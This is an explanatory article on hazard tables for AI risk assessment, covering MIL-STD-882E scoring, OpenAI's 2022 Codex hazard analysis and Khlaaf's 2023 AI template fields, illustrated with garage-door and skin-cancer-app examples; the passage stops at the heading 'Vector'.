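# Hazard-analysis templates for assessing risk in AI systems

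## What is a hazard table in safety engineering?

A hazard table lists the ways a system could cause harm. Each row describes one hazard, with columns for its source, its trigger, the resulting harm, the severity and likelihood of that harm, and what the engineers will do about it. Weapons engineers have used hazard tables for decades, and in 2022 OpenAI adapted the format to Codex, its code-writing model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, then proposed a template for AI systems in general. Both adaptations take much of their vocabulary and scoring from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

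### The vocabulary, on a garage door

An electric garage door opener is a good example for learning the terms because it is simple and electric garage doors have killed people. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) knew of 46 children aged two to 14 who died under garage doors between March 1982 and December 1990.

The **hazard** here is that a motor can drive a heavy door down onto whatever is beneath it and keep pushing. A hazard is a condition, real or potential, that could lead to an unplanned event ending in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment; that is roughly the definition in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the full text of MIL-STD-882E. The condition exists all day, including when the door stands open and nobody is near it. Its **hazard source**, the part of the system it arises from, is the motor drive. A **trigger event**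 turns the hazard into actual **harm**: someone presses the button as a child runs under the door, and the door crushes the child. (Military engineers call the damaging event a "mishap", and their term "causal factor" covers both source and trigger.)

**Risk** combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Two identical openers present the same hazard, but the one in a family garage carries more risk than the one in a locked warehouse that children never enter.

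**Threat** is a security term, which Khlaaf defines as an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the garage, one threat is a thief recording the remote control's radio code and replaying it. A threat can also be a hazard, since a stranger who can close the door from the street can close it on someone.

Three more terms describe things going wrong inside the machine. An **error** is a mistaken human action, such as a programmer typing the wrong force limit, or an incorrect state of the system. A **fault** is the error as it exists in the software, here the wrong number in the controller's code. A **failure** is the system's inability to do a required job within its specified limits, as when the fault stops the door from reversing after it meets an obstacle.

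A hazard can exist without any of those three. An opener built without a reversing mechanism can kill a child even when every part works as the manufacturer intended. This is the main reason to list hazards as well as failures. Khlaaf adds the practical reason that an individual failure is often hard to link to an accident.

### The military standard

The Pentagon published the first MIL-STD-882 in July 1969, and *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) describes it as the department's first system-safety standard. The fifth revision, 882E, dates from May 2012. An amendment called Change 1 followed on September 27, 2023, to bring harm to civilians into safety reviews of weapons. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists a new definition of civilian harm, a mention of civilian-harm requirements among those a program should identify,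 and minor edits to references and wording, but no changes to the scoring.

A replacement for MIL-STD-882E has been under discussion for years. According to Hales, a Pentagon working group identified 31 non-government standards as possible substitutes, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and too little on tracking hazards. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group had counted 62 gaps in 882E itself by October 2024; the Air Force was to draft an 882F only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. No 882F seems to have been published since. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current edition, and an instruction from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated May 1, still refers to 882E's risk levels.

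The process has eight steps, which a team may have to repeat:

1. Document the approach, including who has the authority to accept risk.
2. Identify the hazards, looking at hardware, software, human operators, intended use, the operating environment and the accident record of similar systems.
3. Assess the severity and probability of each hazard's possible harm.
4. Identify mitigations and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
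5. Reduce the risk by choosing and implementing mitigations.
6. Verify that the mitigations are in place and validate that they work, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
7. Accept the remaining risk formally, before exposing anyone or anything to it.
8. Manage the risk for the rest of the system's life, as accidents, user feedback and design changes bring new information.

In Step 7 of *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), the scores determine who can accept a risk. A program manager can accept a Low or Medium risk, but a Serious risk must go to the program executive office and a High risk to the acquisition executive of the whole service or agency. Representatives of the system's users must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

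### How a hazard gets its score

Severity comes in four categories. One qualifying consequence is enough to put a hazard in a category.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
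| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that no longer exist. The numbers in the last column are optional guidance from an appendix. The Department of Defense prefers representative frequency data when a program has it, and otherwise uses the verbal descriptions.

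| Level | For a single item, over its life | For the whole fleet | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some point | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, yet reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
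| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may never happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in a million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

A severity number and a probability letter make a code such as 2B. The current military name for it is Risk Assessment Code, which, Rodriguez explains, replaced older names including "Hazard Risk Index" (HRI). Khlaaf's AI template keeps the older name. The matrix then converts each code to a risk level:

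| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **B Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **C Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **D Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **E Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **F Eliminated** | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

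A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium risk, however improbable the death, unless the designers remove the hazard, which puts it at level F. The standard explicitly rules out using training, warnings or protective equipment to reach level F.

The letter depends heavily on whether the analyst counts one opener or all of them. The 46 deaths average about five a year. Suppose there were 20 million openers in use and each lasted 15 years. The chance that a given opener would ever kill a child was then about 1 in 250,000, which is Remote, so the code is 1D, Serious. For all the openers together, five deaths a year is at least "several times", so the code is 1C, High. Both codes follow the tables correctly, so the appendix describes a frequency as a number of mishaps over a specified exposure and advises programs to define the size of the fleet.

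### Which mitigations come first

The Department of Defense ranks mitigations by how effective it expects them to be, and tells programs to move down the ranking only when the better options are infeasible or insufficient. The first choice is a design that removes the hazard, such as a door that people close by hand. The second is a design change that lowers severity or probability, such as a motor too weak to crush anyone. The third is an engineered safety feature that interrupts an accident as it happens, such as a mechanism that reverses the door when it meets an obstacle. The fourth is a warning device, such as a buzzer that sounds as the door moves. The last group is signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, which programs should avoid relying on alone for any Catastrophic or Critical hazard.

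The American response to the garage door deaths used the third and the fifth kind. Congress required a reversing system on every residential opener made after January 1, 1991. For openers already in people's garages, an information campaign offered a free warning label to stick beside the button and a brochure on teaching children about the door, according to CPSC's *Government And Industry Move To Reduce Garage Door Opener Child Entrapment Deaths*. The agency's chairman also urged owners to replace any opener that could not reverse.

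We can now complete the row for the garage door. The scores are illustrative, and the fleet is all the garage door openers in the country.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Door keeps closing with a person underneath |
| Hazard source | Motor drive with no means of sensing an obstacle |
| Trigger event | Someone presses the button as a child runs under the door |
| Harm | Death or serious injury of the child |
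| Severity | 1, Catastrophic |
| Probability | C, Occasional |
| Initial risk | 1C, High |
| Mitigation | Mechanism that reverses the door on contact; warning label and owner's instructions as a supplement |
| Risk after mitigation | 1D, Serious (a reversing mechanism can drift out of adjustment) |
| Verification | Close the door on a wooden block and check that it reverses |
| Status | Open until the test results are in |

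The mitigation changes the likelihood letter but not the severity number, because a door that came down on a child would still be just as deadly.

### When engineers fill it in, and where they keep it

Engineers fill in the hazard table several times during a program, adding more detail each time. They do the **preliminary hazard analysis** early, when they may have little more than a concept and the accident records of similar machines. It produces an initial list of hazards, a first score for each and some possible mitigations. Under ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, teams use the equivalent exercise to set the first safety requirements and to rule design options in or out while the design is still cheap to change.

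Once there are components, a **subsystem hazard analysis** examines them for malfunctions, timing errors and design defects, and checks whether the mitigations have introduced new hazards. It treats the human operator as another component, with inputs and outputs. The **system hazard analysis** then covers the assembled system, where hazards can arise from the connections between parts. An obstacle sensor and a motor controller might each pass every test separately, but the machine could still crush someone if the sensor's signal reaches the controller half a second late.

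The results go into a **hazard log**, which ASEMS's *Hazard Log* describes as a continually updated record of a system's hazards, accidents and the sequences leading to them. ASEMS notes that an auditor can use the log to see what the program decided, when and why. The American version, the hazard tracking system, holds much more than the garage door row: the software release or hardware version concerned, the person responsible for action, the signed acceptance of the risk, and a history of every change to the entry. Rodriguez explains that entries should stay open because earlier practice let programs "close" a hazard once they had accepted the remaining risk, and they then stopped looking for ways to reduce it further.

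### Random and systematic failure

The probability column works best for parts that wear out. A relay in the opener fails at a rate its manufacturer can measure by running a thousand relays until they break. Such failures are **random**, meaning that nobody can tell which relay will fail next, though the average rate is known. Replacing the relay fixes the problem.

A **systematic** failure comes from the design. If the controller's code has the wrong force limit, every opener with that code, including any replacement, will fail to reverse in the same circumstances. The automotive standard ISO 26262 defines a systematic failure as one whose cause can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Khlaaf argues that all software failures are systematic, and that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the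 design flaws behind them.

Historical data cannot supply the failure probability of a single software function, so the Department of Defense's safety standard uses a second grid for software, which combines severity with the software's degree of control. For example, code that moves a door is "autonomous", the highest of five control categories, if nothing independent can stop it, and "semi-autonomous" if a separate safety device has time to intervene. The grid sets how much checking the software needs. For a potentially fatal hazard, both categories call for analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the team does not do this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

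So the effort put into building and checking the software substitutes for a failure rate that nobody can measure. Civilian standards for safety-critical software take a similar approach. Khlaaf doubts that this approach fully applies to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

### System requirements and safety requirements

A hazard analysis ends by producing safety requirements, which differ from the system requirements the designers started with. A **system requirement** states what the system must do to satisfy the people who want it, while a **safety requirement** limits the harm it may do in the process. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road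 user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car that cuts off a motorcyclist to make its turn meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement.

Khlaaf uses this distinction to argue that AI researchers should not treat "value alignment", the effort to make a system's goals match human values, as the same thing as safety, as they often do. In Khlaaf's account, alignment is a kind of system requirement because it concerns whether the system does what people intend. An alignment researcher could fairly reply that people also intend not to be harmed. Khlaaf answers that a system can meet well-intentioned specifications and still cause harms nobody has explored, so someone still has to assess the risks. The garage door, for example, could cause harm even though it closed at the push of a button, as its makers intended.

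## How was a hazard table first fitted to a language model?

The hazard table was first fitted to Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on code from GitHub. A version of Codex ran GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex and summarized a hazard analysis of it. The method and a sample of the table followed on July 25, 2022, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). Its lead author, Heidy Khlaaf, later wrote the general template for Trail of Bits. The analysis covered the Codex API, through which customers could send the model any prompt and get code back.

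### Why OpenAI tested Codex before listing its hazards

Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex before listing its hazards, an order they admit may seem counterintuitive. They point out that ordinary risk assessments depend on background knowledge about a system's abilities, limits and ways of failing. For example, the designer of a garage door opener can list its hazards from a drawing because the designer already knows what a motor can do. Nobody yet had this knowledge for language models.

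Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 small programming problems they had written, some comparable to simple job-interview questions, and checked each answer automatically. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each, Codex solved 70.2%.

The model did much worse on longer instructions. The same team built artificial problems by chaining simple operations on text, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and found that each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, five more operations would cut it at least 32-fold. A human programmer who can write code for two operations should be able to do so for a chain of any length.

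For the hazard analysis, Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how demanding a request Codex could handle. They borrowed categories from formal specification, the practice of stating a program's required behavior in mathematical logic, and wrote prompts in ordinary English to test each category. Existing measures of code did not help because they describe the finished program, not the difficulty of the request. One counts the independent paths through a program, which indicates how many bugs it may have, and another measures how running time grows with the size of the input.

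Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but had trouble with four or more. It could usually follow a simple rule, such as never dividing by zero, if the task was short. It failed every test of concurrency, where several parts of a program must run at once without interfering with each other. It wrote useful standard code for machine-learning models, though a programmer often had to correct it. It did best when the whole job fitted into one function or module, and it could not handle the requirements for an entire system, such as an aircraft.

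These findings are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. An expert had to interpret each output, and the paper gives no success rates for the categories. Whether the code was correct often depended on a single word in the prompt, so a failure might mean only that the testers had not found the right wording. The authors concede that they could not be certain how proficient Codex was.

### Where the team looked for hazards

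The team then searched for hazards under six groups of hazard sources. They published only the most pressing ones, for lack of space.

| Group of sources | Examples of published hazards |
|---|---|
| Applications | Biased or insecure code; help for laypeople who want to build weapons |
| Alignment | More bugs when the prompt already has bugs; code that looks right but does the wrong thing |
| System design and implementation | Programmers who trust the tool too much and miss safety problems |
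| Regulatory and legal oversight | Unclear liability for copying licensed code; export controls |
| Defense and security | No separate list |
| Economic and environmental impacts | Lost programming jobs; energy use |

"Alignment" here means the degree to which the model's behavior matches what its user intends.

The military standard's definitions of harm cover death, injury, environmental damage and money. A model that outputs text can do harm in other ways, so Khlaaf and colleagues defined four kinds of loss:

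- **L1, direct harm.** Output from the API contributes to physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of an important service, a violation of human rights, or the erosion of democratic structures.
- **L2, incitement, manipulation or radicalization.** Output is a significant cause of someone's decision to hurt themselves or others, or to join an extremist group.
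- **L3, discriminatory harm.** Output contributes to systemic harm against a group, for example when software screens job applicants in a discriminatory way that its managers do not understand.
- **L4, consequential error.** Output leads people or institutions into mistakes that make someone's life worse. A wrong answer about who a celebrity is dating does not count.

They then wrote these losses into the severity categories:

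| Category | Definition for language model APIs |
|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or significant and irreversible environmental damage |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; significant but reversible environmental damage |
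| 3 Major | Injury to, or consequential error affecting, a few people; moderate and reversible environmental damage |
| 4 Minor | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm; minimal environmental damage |

The dollar thresholds of MIL-STD-882E are gone, and the lower two categories have new names. Some of the wording is hard to apply, since "direct harm" is Catastrophic even though L1 includes emotional injury. The probability levels are still the military ones, A to E, and the resulting hazard risk index (HRI) determines who has to decide what:

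| HRI | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Tolerable once ordinary management has looked at it |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Tolerable, and nobody needs to review it |

This scheme is slightly stricter than the matrix in MIL-STD-882E and treats no code more leniently. It puts 3A in the top band, one band higher than the military matrix does, and sends 2D and 3C to upper management, although the military matrix rates both as Medium.

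### The three published rows

The OpenAI table has eight columns. Khlaaf and colleagues filled in three rows as simplified examples, which appear here side by side.

| Column | Weapons | Bias | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | Application: integration into safety-critical systems | Application: all uses | Alignment |
| Hazard description | State actors or others gain an unrestricted ability to build safety-critical systems | Codex writes code with biases that harm or benefit some groups more than others | Codex writes buggy code when the prompt contains bugs, even subtle ones |
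| Trigger events | Someone describes an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex builds part of it | Someone uses Codex to write code that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive trait | A programmer using Copilot enters code with a bug, and Copilot adds more |
| Effects | Malicious groups build deadly systems more easily | An application misgenders people; false stereotypes spread | Insecure software exposes its users' data |
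| HRI | 1E | 2B | 2B |
| Hazard controls | Rate limits; limits on generating nested or helper functions | Usage policies; blocked outputs; documentation; more careful choice of training data | Security analysis tools; training against malicious suggestions; documentation |
| Effect of control on HRI | 3E | 2C | 2C |
| Verification of control | Continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs); continuous evaluation | Red teaming; human evaluation |

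The bias row is rated 2B, with a note that the distribution of the harm is a critical consideration, along with its severity and probability. The note was necessary because an HRI does not include who is harmed.

### What the bias and bug ratings require

The bias and bug hazards both start at 2B, in the "Unacceptable" band. Taken literally, the rule would have barred OpenAI from operating Codex without mitigations. With mitigations, both hazards fall to 2C, which is still "Undesirable", so upper management has to accept or reject each one. The published table has no column for that decision, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone accepted the remaining risk, or why, though OpenAI may have recorded this elsewhere.

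The drop from B to C is a guess. Under the example probabilities in MIL-STD-882E, it means the harm becomes about ten times less likely. Khlaaf and colleagues call the size of each mitigation's effect an open question and say OpenAI would have to evaluate the mitigations over time to find the new HRI. The probability letter is not very stable either. When Khlaaf reused the bias hazard as an example in 2023, the rating was Critical and Occasional (2C), even though no mitigation was listed.

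Chen and colleagues tested the bug hazard experimentally. When they gave Codex prompts containing subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it was capable of. Telling it to write correct code did not close this gap, which was wider for larger models. Documenting the model's limitations would not change that behavior, though it might make programmers check the output more carefully. Automatic analysis of the code should help more, but its most rigorous form, formal verification, was not practical for Python and the other languages Codex mainly wrote.

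The paper offers many other mitigations, including highlighting generated code and adding delays so that programmers review it, but does not rank them. Designers are to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety law that weighs the safety gained against the cost. The military standard, by contrast, ranks design changes first and written warnings last.

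### Can a rate limit make a weapon less deadly?

The mitigations move the weapons hazard from 1E to 3E. Its severity falls two categories, from Catastrophic to Major, and its probability stays the same. Both codes require only an ordinary management review, so the mitigations don't change the decision.

Rate limits also don't seem to lower the severity. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make in a given time, or how many answers come back for each request. This slows down someone trying to build a weapon and gives OpenAI more time to notice unusual activity. Both effects make success less likely, but a weapon built despite them would kill just as many people.

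Rate limits can reduce severity when the harm grows with the volume of output, as it does with fake news articles, but the weapons row does not describe a harm of that kind. The limit on helper functions, the small routines from which programmers assemble larger programs, might restrict users to harmless fragments. But a patient user could join the fragments together, so this limit also mostly affects probability. The table gives no reason for the new severity number. Perhaps the analysts wanted to record an improvement and could not lower the probability letter, since E is already the lowest level for a hazard that still exists.

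The doubtful reduction in severity makes little practical difference while the hazard stays at E, but it starts to matter as soon as the model becomes more capable. At D, a severity of 1 would send the decision to upper management, while a severity of 3 would leave it with ordinary management review. At C, a severity of 1 would mean stopping operations, but a severity of 3 would not.

### When a rating expires

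In the table, Khlaaf and colleagues justified the E rating by saying that Codex, in 2022, could not write code beyond "tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". They warned that the risk might increase as the model advanced. Codex already sometimes wrote simple helper functions without being told to, which they saw as an early sign of progress that might lead to programs with many connected parts.

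The reason they gave no longer holds for current models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

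The time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's method and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.3 in about five months, so an error of that size could not put current models back at the level of Codex in 2022.

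Other results show that this ability is uneven. Newsroom America reported that models in the same METR study had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

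METR's chart measures performance on long software tasks, so it can't directly supply a new weapons rating, which would need tests closer to the hazard. But the explanation given for the 1E rating would no longer hold for a 2026 model. If a new assessment raised the probability by one level, to 1D, the decision would move to upper management. An increase of two levels would mean stopping operations.

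The mitigations can also go out of date. Limiting helper functions was possible for a tool that completed short pieces of code, but it would make a tool that customers pay to write whole programs far less useful. Chen and colleagues expected rate limits and abuse monitoring to contain malware in the near term, but warned that these measures might not be enough as models became more capable.

The verification column of the weapons row calls for continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities, but the table does not specify a result that would require a new rating. For example, the analysts could have written that the E rating applied only until Codex could build a working program across several modules from a high-level description, a limit their own tests had already identified.

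### Khlaaf's later criticism

In 2023 Khlaaf argued that the Codex framework's hazard sources were too general to give analysts a systematic way of finding hazards, and that it was unclear how to carry out the assessment across the many applications of a general-purpose model. The published rows support this criticism. The weapons hazard is listed under Applications, but an analyst could also reasonably have put it under Defense and Security. "Economic and environmental impacts" is a sensible heading for job losses, but it does not prompt analysts to ask which workers would lose their jobs or which product would be responsible. Khlaaf kept the six groups as a preliminary breakdown and added fields that require analysts to specify the application, the people involved and the part of the system where the hazard takes effect.

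## What does each field of the AI template record?

Khlaaf's template has thirteen fields. Seven come from the Codex table, some under new names: hazard source, hazard description, trigger event, potential effects, hazard risk index (HRI), recommended mitigations, and the HRI after mitigation. Khlaaf added an ID and five context fields, which describe the application, the people involved, the vector, any protected characteristics, and the assets at stake. She adapted the context fields from the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving. She left out the Codex table's eighth column, which recorded how to verify that a mitigation worked.

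The table below goes through the fields for an imaginary phone app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. The scores are illustrative.

| Field | Question for the analyst | Good entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | How will other documents refer to this hazard? | H1 | The skin one |
| Hazard source | What part of the system, its development or its use does the hazard come from? | System design: choice of training images | The AI |
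| Hazard description | What condition could lead to harm? | The training images show few cancers on dark skin | Biased model |
| Trigger event | What turns the condition into harm? | A user with dark skin photographs a melanoma, and the app calls it benign | Model error |
| Application/domain | What are people using the system for? | Human health: checking moles at home | General purpose |
| Users/agents | Who is involved, and in what role? | End user, who is also the patient | People |
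| Vector | Through which part does the hazard take effect? | Data: training data | Software |
| Protected characteristics | Does the harm fall more heavily on some group? | Race: users with dark skin | Everyone |
| Assets | What could the organization lose? | Monetary: compensation and the cost of a recall | Data |
| Potential effects | What harm follows, and to whom? | The user delays treatment and may die | False negative |
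| HRI | How severe and how likely is the harm? | 1C, with the test results behind the C | High |
| Recommended mitigations | What specific action would lower the score? | Add images of cancers on dark skin; release the app only if it misses no larger a share of them than on light skin | Improve fairness |
| HRI after mitigation | How much risk remains? | 1D, once new test results support it | Low |

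Most of the poor entries are true. "Biased model" is a fair description of this app, but an engineer who read it would not know what to change or test.

### The three published rows

Khlaaf published three example rows, each from a different application.

| Field | Skin cancer | Vehicle | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: model training | System implementation | Human rights |
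| Hazard description | The dataset does not properly identify or represent some subpopulations | A "not a number" value reaches the speed limit in a self-driving vehicle's planning module | Data or model inputs expose a labeler to material promoting hate crimes against people of the labeler's gender identity |
| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | Imprecise arithmetic and a calculation that yields "not a number" | The labeler works on training the model |
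| Application/domain | Human health | Automotive and transportation | Marketing, advertising and microtargeting |
| Users/agents | End user | Model user | Human in the loop: fine-tuning and corrective |
| Vector | Data: training | Model: source code | Data: training |
| Protected characteristic | Race | N/A | Gender identity |
| Assets | Data | AI system components and subcomponents | Human resources |
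| Potential effects | Higher risk that the classifier calls a cancer benign or misses it | Uncontrolled acceleration, with a higher risk of injury or death | Distress, grief and possible long-term mental illness, such as PTSD |

Khlaaf left the scores and mitigations out of this table to make it easier to present. An appendix repeats the skin-cancer row with an HRI of 2B but leaves the cells for mitigations and for the HRI after mitigation blank.

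### Describing the hazard

The **ID** identifies a hazard in test reports, safety requirements and incident records. Without it, people refer to hazards by row number, which changes when someone sorts the table.

The **hazard source** helps analysts check which parts of the system they have already searched, and it often indicates which team has to act. The labeler row lists its source as "Human Rights", which is not one of the six groups Khlaaf kept from the Codex analysis and is not really a source. The work may violate human rights, but the hazard comes from how the company collects and labels its data. "System design: data labeling" would be a better entry because it would direct analysts to the people who can change the work.

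The **hazard description** and the **trigger event** are easy to mix up. The vehicle row refers to "not a number", the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. The published trigger is a lack of numerical precision and the faulty calculation, but the lack of precision is a permanent property of the code, so it belongs in the description. A more useful trigger would be the driving situation that makes the calculation fail, such as a stationary car whose software divides zero distance by zero time, because testers could reproduce it.

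The description field records the conditions that make an accident possible. The trigger field records the event that sets it off, which helps readers identify mitigations that prevent the event without changing the conditions. For example, the mole app could decline to judge photographs of kinds of skin on which nobody has tested it.

The **potential effects** should include the resulting harm to people, because the severity score depends on it. The vehicle row lists injury and death, and the labeler row lists PTSD. The skin-cancer row lists only a wrong classification, which is an error in the model's output. An analyst who wrote "death from an untreated melanoma" would have had to consider severity 1, the category for deaths, instead of the 2 in Khlaaf's appendix.

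### Application and domain

The template offers 17 domains, which fall into five rough groups:

| Group | Domains |
|---|---|
| Public life | Law; government and civics; social and political advocacy; security and defence |
| Business | Marketing, advertising and microtargeting; finance and economics; manufacturing and commerce |
| Information and culture | Journalism and media; communications; arts and culture |
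| Health, learning and work | Human health; productivity and education; opportunity and livelihood |
| Technology and nature | Automotive and transportation; safety-critical and infrastructure; science, technology, engineering and mathematics; conservation |

The Codex analysis had already given some of these as examples of applications, including human health as well as opportunity and livelihood. Khlaaf presents the list as a starting point and tells analysts to define the domain to suit the actual deployment. A company that sells a general-purpose model for several uses must assess each use separately.

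The application field lets an analyst score the same fault differently for different uses, which matters a great deal in two of the published rows. A program for sorting holiday photos that was trained on too few pictures of dark skin might put some pictures in the wrong album, but the same gap in a cancer classifier can lead to someone's death. Similarly, "not a number" in a film recommendation would probably produce an error message, while in a vehicle's speed limit it can cause a crash.

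The domain adds much less to the labeler row because it barely affects the harm. Reading hateful material can injure a labeler whether the model is used to sell shoes or moderate a forum. The domain may still help the company identify the project responsible.

The domains also overlap. A self-driving car belongs under both "automotive and transportation" and "safety-critical and infrastructure", because the first is an industry and the second describes how much depends on the system. An organization that wants to search its table by domain needs to either set a rule for choosing one or allow both to be entered.

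### Users and agents

The template has 16 human roles, including end user, model user, model subject, data subject, data owner, model owner and data labeler. Khlaaf does not define them individually. Presumably a hospital that builds a service on someone else's model is a model user, a doctor who opens the service is an end user, and the patient it assesses is a model subject.

The other nine are kinds of "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated decision. They come from *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on why regulators put people into automated systems.

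| Role | Why the person is there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors or bias, or adapt a result to the circumstances | A reviewer checks an automated accusation of fraud |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes over from the autopilot |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | To avoid treating someone as an object | A person takes part in an important decision about someone's life |
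| Accountability | To bear responsibility | A doctor makes the final decision after reading the software's advice |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | A reviewer whose presence ticks a box |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A person approves each trade made by a high-speed trading program |
| Warm body | To keep a human job | A truck driver stays in a truck that could drive itself |
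| Interface | To help others use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details |

**Friction** is unusual because the benefit comes from the person's slowness. For example, the "I am not a robot" box on a website makes the user complete a step by hand so that a program cannot finish the transaction alone. If a company gave its trade approvers a button that accepted 500 trades at once, they would still be in the loop but would no longer slow the trades down.

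A **warm body** is a person kept in the loop to protect their job. Crootof and colleagues say that how well the person performs hardly matters for this purpose, but warn that protecting doctors' jobs would be a mistake if it led to more injured patients. An analyst should therefore count a warm body as a mitigation only if separate evidence shows that the person catches errors.

*Metis AI* (2026) uses "warm body in the loop" in a second sense, to mean someone who only appears to provide human control. This is close to what Crootof and colleagues call a stand-in. Anyone using the template should record which meaning they intend.

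These roles are useful mainly because the analyst has to state what a human reviewer is supposed to do and then check whether the reviewer can do it. Crootof and colleagues cite 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. "Resilience" would be a bad entry for those drivers because nobody can prevent a crash in that time. "Accountability" would be more accurate, since the driver could still take the blame.

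A reviewer with more time may also miss many errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud, and an audit found that 93% of the automated accusations were wrong. When a human reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. So even when "corrective" is the right entry, it does not show that the correction works well.

One person can have several roles at once, although each published row gives only one. These roles can conflict. For example, a doctor needs time with each patient's file to correct errors, but a hospital that also employs the doctor as an interface may want patients to move through quickly.

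The labeler row has a more basic problem. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as someone involved in a single, particular decision, but a labeler works on the training data, usually long before the model makes any decision about a customer. Khlaaf's "fine-tuning and corrective" role therefore stretches the original category. This is defensible, since Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading because it hides the people who design systems and choose their data. However, the template also has a separate role for data labelers, which the published row does not use. If another analyst used it, hazards to labelers would be split between the two roles, and a search under only one would miss some of them.

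*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines "human in the loop" more strictly, as a person without whom the process cannot produce a decision. Someone who must approve each trade meets this definition, but a pilot who takes over only in an emergency does not, although the template would list the pilot as a human in the loop.

The list also has no category for bystanders. The vehicle row names the "model user", but uncontrolled acceleration also endangers pedestrians and people in other cars. An analyst could call them model subjects because the car's software is tracking them, but that term fits poorly for a pedestrian the software failed to detect. Adding "bystander" would be simpler, and Khlaaf encourages organizations to extend the lists.

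The role field does not distinguish the person who is harmed from the person who causes or should prevent the harm. It identifies the victim in the labeler row, but in a row about a careless fraud reviewer it would identify someone who failed to protect the victim. A short note such as "harmed" or "expected to catch the error" would remove the ambiguity.

### Vector

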